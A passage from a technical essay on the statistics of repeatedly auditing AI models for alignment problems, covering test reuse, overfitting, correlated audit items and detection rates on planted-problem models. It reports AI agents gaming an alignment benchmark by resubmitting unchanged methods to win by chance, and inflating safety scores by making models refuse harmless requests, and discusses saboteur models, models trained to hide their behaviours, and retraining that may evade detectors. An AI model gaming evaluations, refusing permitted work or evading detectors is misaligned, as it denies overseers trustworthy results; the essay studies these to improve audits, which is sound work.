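Before drawing any items, the auditor can publish the list of risks, their definitions and the pass marks without weakening the statistical validity of the audit's verdicts, because none of this reveals which items the audit contains. The same is true of a description of the detectors, although it might help a developer train a model that evades them. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) makes a similar distinction between guidance about a problem and information about particular test cases. It reports an experiment with three methods in which AI agents repeatedly improve a program. In some runs,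 the agents could read the evaluator's source code, which revealed both the scoring rule and the fixed test cases.

Access to the code raised the score on the original test cases by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on cases with new kinds of signal and noise. One method still gained 0.066 on the new cases, which suggests it learned something useful, while the other two each lost 0.020. With only three runs per configuration, the differences between the methods may be partly due to chance.

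A report can still do harm after the test cases are removed from it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that when an AI system revises a prompt automatically, detailed criticism can end up in the new prompt almost word for word.

How much the auditor can disclose therefore depends on how many candidates the developer expects to submit. In the five-risk audit with 2,000 shared items, naming the worst risk after each failure reduces the limit from 220 consultations to 4. A developer who can retrain only three times loses nothing from the lower limit and learns which risk to address each time. A developer who expects more attempts could get a separate verdict on each risk for up to seven candidates if each risk has its own 2,000 items. More detailed results, such as flag rates or the prompts that set off a detector, are better reported only for the open items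 described earlier.

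## How much overfitting does test reuse cause in practice?

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, advises researchers to keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of their analysis. In practice, researchers have reused the same public test sets in thousands of papers, usually knowing the earlier scores. Studies that checked such results on new data found much less adaptive overfitting than the worst-case theorems allow. Most of this evidence concerns whether the best model on the old data is still the best on the new data. That standard is too weak for an audit, which compares each candidate with a fixed pass mark.

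### Two rebuilt image benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs, with 10 and 1,000 classes respectively. By 2019, researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new sets.

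Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. This looks like overfitting, but a drop can have other causes. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ be a model's measured error rates on the two test sets, and let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be its error rates on the populations behind them, which may differ slightly. The rise in measured error is then

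$$e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}=(p_{\text{old}}-e_{\text{old}})+(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})+(e_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{new}}).$$

The *adaptivity gap*, $p_{\text{old}}-e_{\text{old}}$, grows if researchers tune their models to the old test set. The *distribution gap*, $p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}$, is positive if the new population is harder. The remainder is sampling error on the new images, which was only about 1 point, too small to explain the drop.

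To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. The later, more accurate ones came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set. The models kept nearly the same order on new images, but the later ones' lead over older models grew. It should have shrunk if tuning had inflated their scores. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

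A distribution gap, however, was easy to create. For ImageNet, the researchers made three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled images. The sets differed in how often paid workers had picked each image as an example of its class.

| How the images were chosen | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
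| At random from those picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

An auditor who wrote new scenarios to check for overfitting would face the same difficulty, because a slight change in the scenarios' style could move the flag rate by more than the 5-point tolerance. A cleaner check is to collect more items than necessary at the start, split them at random and hide one part for years. Recht and colleagues wished they could have done this.

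Their method also couldn't detect overfitting that affected all models equally. If reuse had inflated every score by 3 points, the models would still be in the right order and later gains would still be real, so the error would hardly matter to someone choosing between models. But in an audit, the same error would make every flag rate 3 points too low, and some candidates would pass when they should have failed.

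### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions come close to the cleaner design. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout the competition, but a private test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. If the organisers split the test data at random, both sets represent the same population, and a gap between public and private scores that is too large to be chance suggests adaptive overfitting.

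In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared public and private results for more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data, models and scoring rules. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper that favours competitions, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that years of reuse had done so little damage.

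*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a particle-physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. A graph of that score has a sharp peak that is missing from the graph of its private score.

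*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also shows competitions with wide gaps between public and private scores, and examines two closely, including the M5 forecasting contest. These gaps are harder to interpret because the private data in a forecasting contest often come from a later period. The world may have changed in the meantime, which would produce a gap even without overfitting.

### Tuning directly on the test set

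Old leaderboards can't show what a model's score would have been if its makers had never seen the test results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this in a controlled experiment. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. The experiment covered five benchmarks and eight model architectures on each, and repeated the following steps 30 times per architecture:

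1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings and train a model with each.
3. Choose the model with the highest validation accuracy, and separately the one with the highest test accuracy.
4. Compare the test accuracy of these two models.

The difference is the advantage gained by choosing on the test data. It can't be negative, and it is zero if both rules pick the same model.

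This took 36,000 trained models in all. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation, not from the paper, of how large the gap would be if all 30 models were equally good and made their mistakes independently.

| Benchmark | Approximate test examples | Average gap | Runs with no gap | Gap if the models were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 48% | 0.5 points |
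| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 736 | 1.1 points | 41% | 3.7 points |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 20% | 1.8 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 points | 13% | 2.7 points |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 509 | 1.8 points | 26% | 4.2 points |

The measured gaps are between a quarter and a half of those in the last column. Some settings really are better than others, so the best score isn't due to luck alone, and the same model often scores best on both sets. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the gap was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

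Tuning on the test set hardly affected the ranking of architectures. The ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. The researchers also retested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images from the earlier replication. The models chosen on test data scored 86.12% and those chosen on validation data scored 86.16%, so the small advantage from choosing on test data had disappeared.

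These results are weak evidence about retraining after a failed audit, because the settings were drawn at random and did not depend on earlier scores. Only the final choice used the test data, so the ordinary union bound for candidates named in advance already covers this case. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results, including manual tuning, could produce larger gaps. One model family with 100 settings per run and larger data sets gave similar results, but the experiment did not cover long searches or years of reuse by many research groups.

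### Do the explanations carry over to audits?

One explanation for these small gaps is that competing models tend to be alike. Mania and colleagues (2019), cited by Fregonara and colleagues, found that models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, choosing the one that scores higher can inflate the test result only slightly by chance.

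In the running example, suppose ten candidates all have a population flag rate of 12%, and the developer keeps the one with the lowest measured rate. If the items flagged for one candidate are unrelated to those flagged for another, the chosen candidate will look about 1.1 points better than it is. If any two candidates' flags differ on only 80 of the 2,000 items, it will look about 0.5 points better.

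Retrained candidates probably resemble one another, but a developer who has just failed an audit will be trying to change what the detector picks up. Retraining may also change a model's activations so much that the auditor has to fit a new probe, which could introduce further differences. An auditor could check how similar the candidates are by counting how many items change status from one to the next, and keeping the count private.

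Another explanation is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so learning that a guess is wrong reveals very little about the right answer. A detector that only flags or doesn't flag an item lacks this protection, because ruling out one answer reveals the other. However, the three language tasks in the tuning experiment also have two answers each, and their average gaps were still below 2 points. Having only two answers therefore doesn't have to cause serious overfitting, at least when nobody is attacking the test.

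People may also use feedback poorly. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt model analysts who gradually forget old results, or who stick to their first impressions and give less weight to later results. The error bounds for such analysts lie between those for fixed queries and those for a hostile analyst with perfect memory. A team that mostly reacts to its latest failed audit would fit this description fairly well, but AI agents that log every result might not.

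Recht and colleagues mention two possible explanations for limited overfitting. One is Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers follow the Ladder without knowing it, and the other is that standard training methods may produce only a limited variety of models. In an audit, pass/fail reports would hide small differences much as the Ladder does. Retrained candidates could plausibly be similar to one another too, which fits the earlier finding that a short prompt can convey most successful research strategies. But Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation, even for the benchmarks they studied.

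### The winner's curse in prompt search

Developers now use software to search for better prompts. The software tries many instructions on a benchmark, improves the promising ones and returns a winner. That winner's score is likely to be too high, because luck on those particular items helped it win. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a reporting method named SIREN to correct it:

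1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of $K$ prompts or programs.
2. Take benchmark items that the search never used and split them at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Let $s_k$ be the score of option $k$ on the scoring part, and give that option the weight $q_k=e^{s_k/\tau}/\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}e^{s_\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers.
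4. Average the held-out scores of all the options, using these weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other random splits and average the results.

SIREN then calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the benchmark items, without rerunning the search. The calculation accounts for each item's effect on the result through both the held-out scores and the choice of weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN in simulations and on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, with eleven open-weight models and two ways of searching for prompts. They found that the winning prompt's score could be too high, and that reporting it could even change the conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. SIREN's estimates stayed close to the value they were meant to estimate.

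That value describes a system that chooses from the shortlist at random, with a slight preference for better prompts. The preference is slight because the experiments used $\tau=1$, which makes the weights nearly equal. For example, if one prompt scores 80% and another 60%, they get weights of 55% and 45%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the value can differ from the performance of the prompt that the search returned. Their guarantee also assumes a large number of items and applies only to the frozen shortlist, not to the search that produced it.

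SIREN can't make audit items valid again once they have influenced retraining, because it requires items that weren't used in the search. An auditor who has such items can simply run the finished candidate on them. For an audit, the useful part of the method is that it separates the items used to choose a model from those used to report its score.

### Automated researchers training against alignment tests

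*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to retraining a model until it passes its alignment tests. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the developers. They tried to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests.

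Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. It kept notes on its own attempts and could see the other agents' results on a shared leaderboard. The agents submitted between 44 and 221 methods per problem.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise, with about 200 test examples each on average. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

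$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. It then combined these fractions into a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so agents had to improve every benchmark. They knew the benchmarks' names and saw all the scores, but not the test examples. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

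The researchers kept two further tests away from the agents: another benchmark for the same problem, and Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the result.

The best methods achieved 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy, the lowest share, and 96% for reward hacking, the highest. On all ten problems, the leaderboard winner also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For the Petri test, the researchers chose the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score, so only Petri played no part in the selection. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

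#### Where the gains stopped carrying over

Optimising for several benchmarks at once seems to have been important for getting improvements that carry over to unseen ones. When a team of agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winner achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −12%, 2% and 69% on three unseen ones. In a larger experiment, three teams each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark and trained 453 models in total. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its winner's average change on three unseen ones was close to zero.

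Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods did not always produce better behaviour in conversation. For two problems, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
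| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. After that, the agents may have started to fit peculiarities of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may instead have reached their limits, or that progress may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per problem.

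None of these comparisons isolates adaptive overfitting. Petri and the unseen benchmarks use different scenarios from the optimised ones, so a gain that fails to carry over may reflect that difference in distribution. Measuring the adaptivity gap would require fresh examples drawn in the same way as those the agents optimised. Chen and colleagues note that the top score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. With only 200 examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the probability of a 5-point overestimate is at most 37%, even for a single model chosen in advance.

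Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts it examined, and in 26 of the 39 the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One such resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no cheating attempt became a reported result.

In separate week-long runs on two larger models, agents optimised Petri scores directly across ten kinds of harm. They could easily improve these scores by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On the smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48 on the paper's combined measure, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected the higher-scoring model because a different measurement showed that it refused too much. More audit items of the same kind would not have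 exposed the problem, because the model's improved score was real.

#### What behavioural tests can't show

All the tests in this experiment measure only what a model writes or does, not its activations. A model that stops lying in conversation may have lost the internal pattern that a deception probe detects, or may still have it and act on it only in situations the tests didn't cover. The results therefore can't show how many retrainings it would take to pass an interpretability audit, or whether a model that passed would also pass on fresh items.

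Some of the agents' methods could also interfere with a detector. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods used activation steering, typically to push a model's activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy and then train on the resulting answers. If a probe relies on the same direction, its flag rate might fall more than sycophancy does. The experiment did not test for this, but researchers could do so by running a reserved detector on models saved throughout the search and comparing its flag rates with the Petri scores and with flag rates on fresh audit items.

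## What counts as the sample in an interpretability audit?

The limits on consultations given so far all assume that the audit's 2,000 items are independent draws from one population. Real audits rarely meet this condition. An auditor may write 100 scenarios and have a language model produce 20 versions of each. A detector that flags one version will often flag the others too, so each new version adds less information than a new scenario would. The sample size could also be the number of tokens, prompts, scenarios, models or auditors, and the right choice depends on what the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about.

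### Units and populations

Published audits vary in how many models and investigators they use. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure by asking an auditor to tell apart five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign. AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, has far more models but uses an AI agent as the investigator. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams of people investigated the chocolate-loving model without knowing how it had been trained.

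| Unit | What it can represent | Number in a published audit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | More tokens from the same prompts | Every token of 50 prompts (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
| Prompt or conversation | New prompts based on the same scenarios | About 2,100 conversations (Treutlein and colleagues) |
| Scenario template | New scenarios from the same source | About 700 (Treutlein and colleagues) |
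| Model organism | Other models given problems in the same way | 56 (Sheshadri and colleagues); 5 (Treutlein and colleagues) |
| Audit team | Other auditors with the same access | 4 (Anthropic); 1 (Treutlein and colleagues) |
| Interpretability method | Other methods | 5 (Sheshadri and colleagues) |

Counting tokens gives the most misleading sample size. A probe can score every token, so 2,000 prompts of 500 tokens each produce a million scores. But if the model recognises a prompt as a test, that may affect all 500 of that prompt's scores. Scoring every token therefore adds detail about those 2,000 prompts but provides little evidence about new ones.

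Repeating a prompt has a similar limitation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to find its cause. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt and tries 5 to 15 edits per investigation, so one investigation can involve 150 to 450 responses to edited prompts, all about a single behaviour.

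### Twenty versions of a hundred scenarios

In the running example, suppose the 2,000 items come from 100 templates with 20 variants each, and the detector flags 10% of items overall. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the detector's flags on two variants of the same template, and suppose $\rho = 0.3$. If the detector flags one variant, the probability that it flags each other variant of that template is 37%.

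Survey statisticians have a formula, the *design effect*, for how much such grouping reduces the information in a sample. With $n$ items in groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{2{,}000}{1+19\times0.3}\approx299.$$

In other words, the measured flag rate varies by chance about as much as it would with 299 independent items. Putting this number into Hoeffding's inequality is only an approximation, because the inequality applies to independent draws and the design effect describes only the variance. It gives

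$$e^{-2\times0.05^2\times299}\approx0.22.$$

The chance of a misleading result for a single candidate could be as high as 22%, but the auditor allows only 5%. By this standard, the audit can't support even one consultation, because that would require about 600 independent items. The sharper bound for yes/no data gives 3.9%, though with a weaker guarantee. That allows one consultation but no reuse.

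In the next table, only the number of templates changes. The total stays at 2,000 items and the correlation at 0.3. The limits assume that the audit reports only pass or fail and that the items are retired at the first passing verdict. Like the other calculations for the running example, these limits don't come from a paper.

| Templates | Variants of each | Effective sample size | Limit on consultations |
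|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,101 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,538 | 109 |
| 500 | 4 | 1,053 | 9 |
| 200 | 10 | 541 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 299 | 0 |

Writing more variants would hardly help. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 333, however many variants each template has.

An auditor can avoid the approximation by treating the average flag rate on each template as one draw between 0 and 1. If the templates are independent, Hoeffding's inequality then applies exactly, with $n=100$. This stricter method gives a bound of 61% for one candidate. The bound holds whatever the correlation is, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that a correlation measured on the first candidate will hold for the fifth. Retraining can change the correlation. For example, a developer who repairs a model's behaviour in only some scenarios may produce a candidate that is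 flagged on nearly all variants of one template and none of another.

The original limit of 1,101 still holds if the auditor wants to know only how often the detector would flag new variants of the same 100 templates. The sample is then the 2,000 variants, provided that the auditor generates them independently. But the result would not apply to scenarios outside those templates, which are most of what a deployed model will encounter.

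Treutlein and colleagues' conversations are much less repetitive, with about three for each seed instruction, a short description that the auditing tool Petri develops into a scenario. If conversations from the same seed had a correlation of 0.3, the 2,100 conversations would be worth about 1,310 independent ones. A larger obstacle is that the seeds aren't a random sample of the situations that arise when people use Claude. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts. The scores are still useful for comparing models on the same mix.

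### Which guarantees survive when items are related

Counting transcripts still works when items are grouped, because the description-length theorem needs only a bound $q$ on the chance of a misleading result for each fixed candidate. An auditor can keep the same counting rules and use a larger $q$ to account for the grouping. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) proves a version of the result for correlated data.

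Differential privacy is less robust because the swapping argument behind it fails if 19 variants of the replaced item stay in the audit. The reports can still reveal a lot about the template all 20 items share, and the candidate may do unusually well on all of them.

Kontorovich and colleagues measure this problem with *Gibbs dependence*, written $\psi$, which is the average amount by which the probabilities for one item can change once all the other items are known. It runs from 0 for independent items to 1. Their theorem adds $2\psi$ to the error, so a tolerance of 5 points requires $\psi$ to be below 0.025. In the template audit, the other 19 variants reveal which template an item came from. If the source could have supplied many other templates, $\psi$ is close to 1 and the error bound is too large to guarantee anything.

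A better proof couldn't remove this extra error. Kontorovich and colleagues construct a data set in which each record has probability $\psi$ of being a copy of one shared random point. A differentially private procedure can find the repeated point and return a function that flags only that point. With high probability, the function flags at least a fraction $\psi/2$ of the records, although its rate in the population is zero.

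Another approach allows related records but only *concentrated* queries, whose measured values would be close to their population values if nobody had used the data to choose them. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) proves that methods which add noise to averages can then handle only about $n$ adaptive queries, compared with about $n^2$ for independent data. The data set in the proof closely resembles an extreme version of the template audit, in which a limited number of distinct elements each appear many times. The attacker asks about one part of the population at a time and gradually works out which element the sample contains.

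### How often does an audit catch a planted problem?

An audit's *detection rate* is how often it catches a model with a real problem. A valid flag rate doesn't establish this, so researchers estimate it by running the audit on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known problem. In this estimate, each model counts as one unit, however many prompts the auditor uses.

In Treutlein and colleagues' test, the auditor identified all three saboteurs and both benign models within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. But an auditor with a detection rate well below 100% could easily catch three saboteurs out of three. If the true rate is $p$ and the three results are independent, the chance of catching all three is $p^3$, which equals 5% when $p=0.05^{1/3}\approx0.37$. The test therefore shows, with 95%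 confidence, that the detection rate is at least 37%. To establish a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, the auditor would have to catch 29 saboteurs in a row.

The table gives the same one-sided 95% bound for other ways of counting the results. These bounds are calculated from the published counts and do not appear in either paper.

| Result | Successes | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
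| Treutlein and colleagues, saboteurs identified by the auditor | 3 of 3 models | 37% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, saboteurs surfaced by the automated agent alone | 1 of 3 models | 2% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, benign models cleared | 2 of 2 models | 22% |
| Anthropic's 2025 game, teams with model weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | 37% |
| Anthropic's 2025 game, counted by model | 1 of 1 model | 5% |

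Even these bounds are generous, because all five models in the saboteur test were versions of the same model and one person judged them all. A lucky guess about where to look could have helped with every saboteur. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide their sabotage. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a different auditor would perform, and weaker evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

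The automated agent's failures also raise the question of whether to use a flag rate at all. The agent produced incriminating conversations for all three saboteurs, and its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly. But two saboteurs had average scores similar to those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in various ways. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations. In the running example, a saboteur that the detector flags on 1% of items would pass comfortably, even if all 20 flagged items contained clear evidence of sabotage.

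#### One model, four teams

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered its hidden objective. A fourth team could only send the model messages and failed. The organisers had planned only one team with access to sparse autoencoders, but when one member succeeded before most of the others were awake, they split the team so that the rest could continue. Without the split, the teams with weights and training data would have had two successes out of two, and the lower bound on the success rate would have been 22% instead of 37%.

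All four teams investigated the same model, so their success is almost no evidence of how often such teams would succeed with other models. Their effort also ranged from 1.5 to more than 70 researcher-hours. Anthropic concludes that the sample is too small for strong claims about which approach works best.

#### Fifty-six models with fourteen behaviours

AuditBench has a more useful number of models, 56. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. Their agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set. With only ordinary chat access, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

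If the 896 runs were independent, a standard 95% margin of error would be about 3 points. But the results depend heavily on the behaviour. The agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. For predicting success on a new behaviour, the effective sample size is closer to 14, the number of behaviours, than to 896. In the worst case, where the agent finds each behaviour either always or never, the margin of error would be about 25 points.

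The way researchers train the models also matters. Averaged over the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the kind of model that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind is most like a future model with a problem that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many kinds, although their main results all come from models built on Llama 3.3 70B.

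Models produced in the same way can also share accidental defects. A check of 11,060 investigations found that some models went on to write the user's next message after finishing their own. Of the 2,240 investigations with this fault, 2,235 involved models trained with the same anti-confession method, one of two used. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the fault to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed it, an agent could have learned to recognise the fault instead of the planted behaviours, and would have looked better on many models at once.

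#### From planted problems to natural ones

Detection rates measured on model organisms may not apply to problems that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games. AI agents read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also read the model's activations with one of the tools, but none of these predicted better than agents that had only the conversation.

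The agents in CHIVE already knew which behaviour to explain, so it doesn't measure a detection rate. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour. They also note that auditors often want to know what a model believed, which differs from what would have changed its answer. Still, all three tools had been selected for their success on deliberately altered models, and their advantage disappeared on ordinary ones. An auditor shouldn't assume that a detection rate carries over between these two populations.

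### Holding back a whole method

A developer could use probes freely during development and keep sparse autoencoders in reserve. For conclusions about the reserved detector's flag rate, the sample is still the audit items, and the earlier limits apply. The developer may also hope to conclude that a model which passes a method nobody trained against would pass other methods. The sample for that conclusion is the set of reserved methods, which here contains only sparse autoencoders.

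With one method as the sample ($n=1$) and a 5-point tolerance, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error probability of up to 99.5%, which is effectively no guarantee. Adding a few more methods wouldn't solve the problem, because the inequality assumes random draws from a defined population, whereas researchers invent methods, often by adapting existing ones.

The five AuditBench tools that read or alter activations work at only two layers of the model. Sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which translates intermediate activations into predicted words, read the same layer on the same 50 prompts. The other three tools all work at one earlier layer. If a problem didn't show up in one of those layers, several tools might miss it at once.

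Reserving a method keeps training from directly rewarding evasion of it, but a model might evade it anyway. Researchers could test for this by training models against one method, auditing them with several others, and then repeating the experiment with a different method in training. The results would be evidence about the methods tested, but no sampling theorem would justify extending them to a method that doesn't exist yet.

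### Tuning detectors on the models that test them

Researchers have to choose a detector's settings using some set of models. If they then measure the detection rate on those same models, the result may be too high, because they have adapted the audit to those model organisms. Similarly, a candidate's flag rate may be too low after repeated consultations of the audit, because the developer has adapted the candidate to the audit items.

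Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools and used them to compare 9 steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering sparse autoencoder features and 15 logit lens thresholds. They judged each setting by whether the tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, rather than by the agent's final success rate. This probably reduced overfitting.

Twelve models are very few for estimating a detection rate. For one threshold fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the estimate only to within 35 percentage points with 95% confidence. For the best of 11 thresholds, the margin grows to 47 points. The real error is probably much smaller, but that can't be established from these 12 models.

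The reported averages include the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to choose the tools' settings. In one of the paper's most striking examples of a useful interpretability tool, the agent discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference on a model chosen in advance. But the researchers selected this example from many results, and the model appears to be one of the 12.

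A cleaner estimate would exclude every model with a behaviour used in tuning, even if that model was trained differently from the development models. The 12 development models cover 6 behaviours, so 32 models with the other 8 behaviours would remain. An auditor who keeps adjusting a detector would need another group of models and behaviours that stays unused until the detector is final.

### Investigators who follow leads

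The detector in the running example processes the same 2,000 items for every candidate, but a human investigator or AI agent usually chooses each test after seeing the result of the last one. In Anthropic's 2025 game, one team began by chatting with the model and noting its odd habits. The team found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, and then examined similar features. One of these led to training examples in which the organisers had mistakenly left some hidden reasoning. The team imitated the format of this reasoning to make the model reveal more habits, then listed those habits in a new prompt. Among the features most active on that prompt, the team found the one for reward-model errors.

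The team never sampled at random and didn't need to. Once it had found the documents from which the model had learned about reward-model errors, it could check the discovery by asking the model to list those errors. Similarly, a conversation in which a model deletes safety checks is evidence of a problem however the auditor found it.

Following leads invalidates rates calculated along the way. If an investigator tries prompts until some look suspicious and then writes more like them, the share of suspicious prompts reflects the investigator's choices. Finding nothing is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows which other leads a different early result would have suggested.

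The union bound can cover a choice made after looking at the data if the auditor lists all the options in advance. Suppose the investigator can pick any one of a million sparse autoencoder features as the detector after seeing all the data, with a fixed rule for when the feature counts as active. Covering all million choices for one candidate takes about 3,360 independent items, compared with 600 for a feature named beforehand. But no such list exists if the investigator can invent any hypothesis. The alternative is to turn the finding into a fixed test and run it on items the investigator hasn't seen.

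An auditor can also treat the entire investigation as the detector. In AuditBench, the agent has fixed instructions and a budget of 25,000 tokens, and each run ends in one success or failure. The agent can adapt freely within a run, which still counts as one result, and it can start the next run with no memory of the previous one.

People can't start fresh in this way, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that auditing games can't be repeated with participants who already know the answer. When a developer retrains a failed candidate, the same human auditor will approach the new one with the old findings in mind. Those findings may help the auditor spot a problem that survived retraining, but they may also distract the auditor from a new one. A detection rate measured with auditors who knew nothing about the model therefore no longer applies.

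## What does a pass after several failures say about the model?

Suppose nine candidates fail the reserved audit and the tenth passes with a flag rate of 9.5%. If the auditor has stayed within the limits on consultations, the developer can be 95% confident that the tenth candidate's population value is at most 14.5%. The probability that the model is free of the problem is a separate quantity, which depends on how often models with and without the problem pass and how common each kind was among the candidates.

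Extra audit items don't help with any of these. For example, a detector might have a population flag rate of 20% on nine in ten models with the problem, but only 5% on the rest, which it misses. About one flawed model in ten would then get a false pass, whether the audit has 2,000 items or 200,000.

The limits on consultations keep overfitting from making this figure worse. A model at 20% could pass only if its measured rate were at least 10 points too low, which valid verdicts rule out with 95% confidence. But the limits can't fix an audit that was a poor guide to safety to begin with.

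### Discarding failures and starting again

In 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that checking finished models against a detector is very different from training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which would produce an aligned model. Here, an *aligned* model is free of the problem the audit looks for, and a *misaligned* model has it. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, discarding the model and trying another idea after each failure until one passes.

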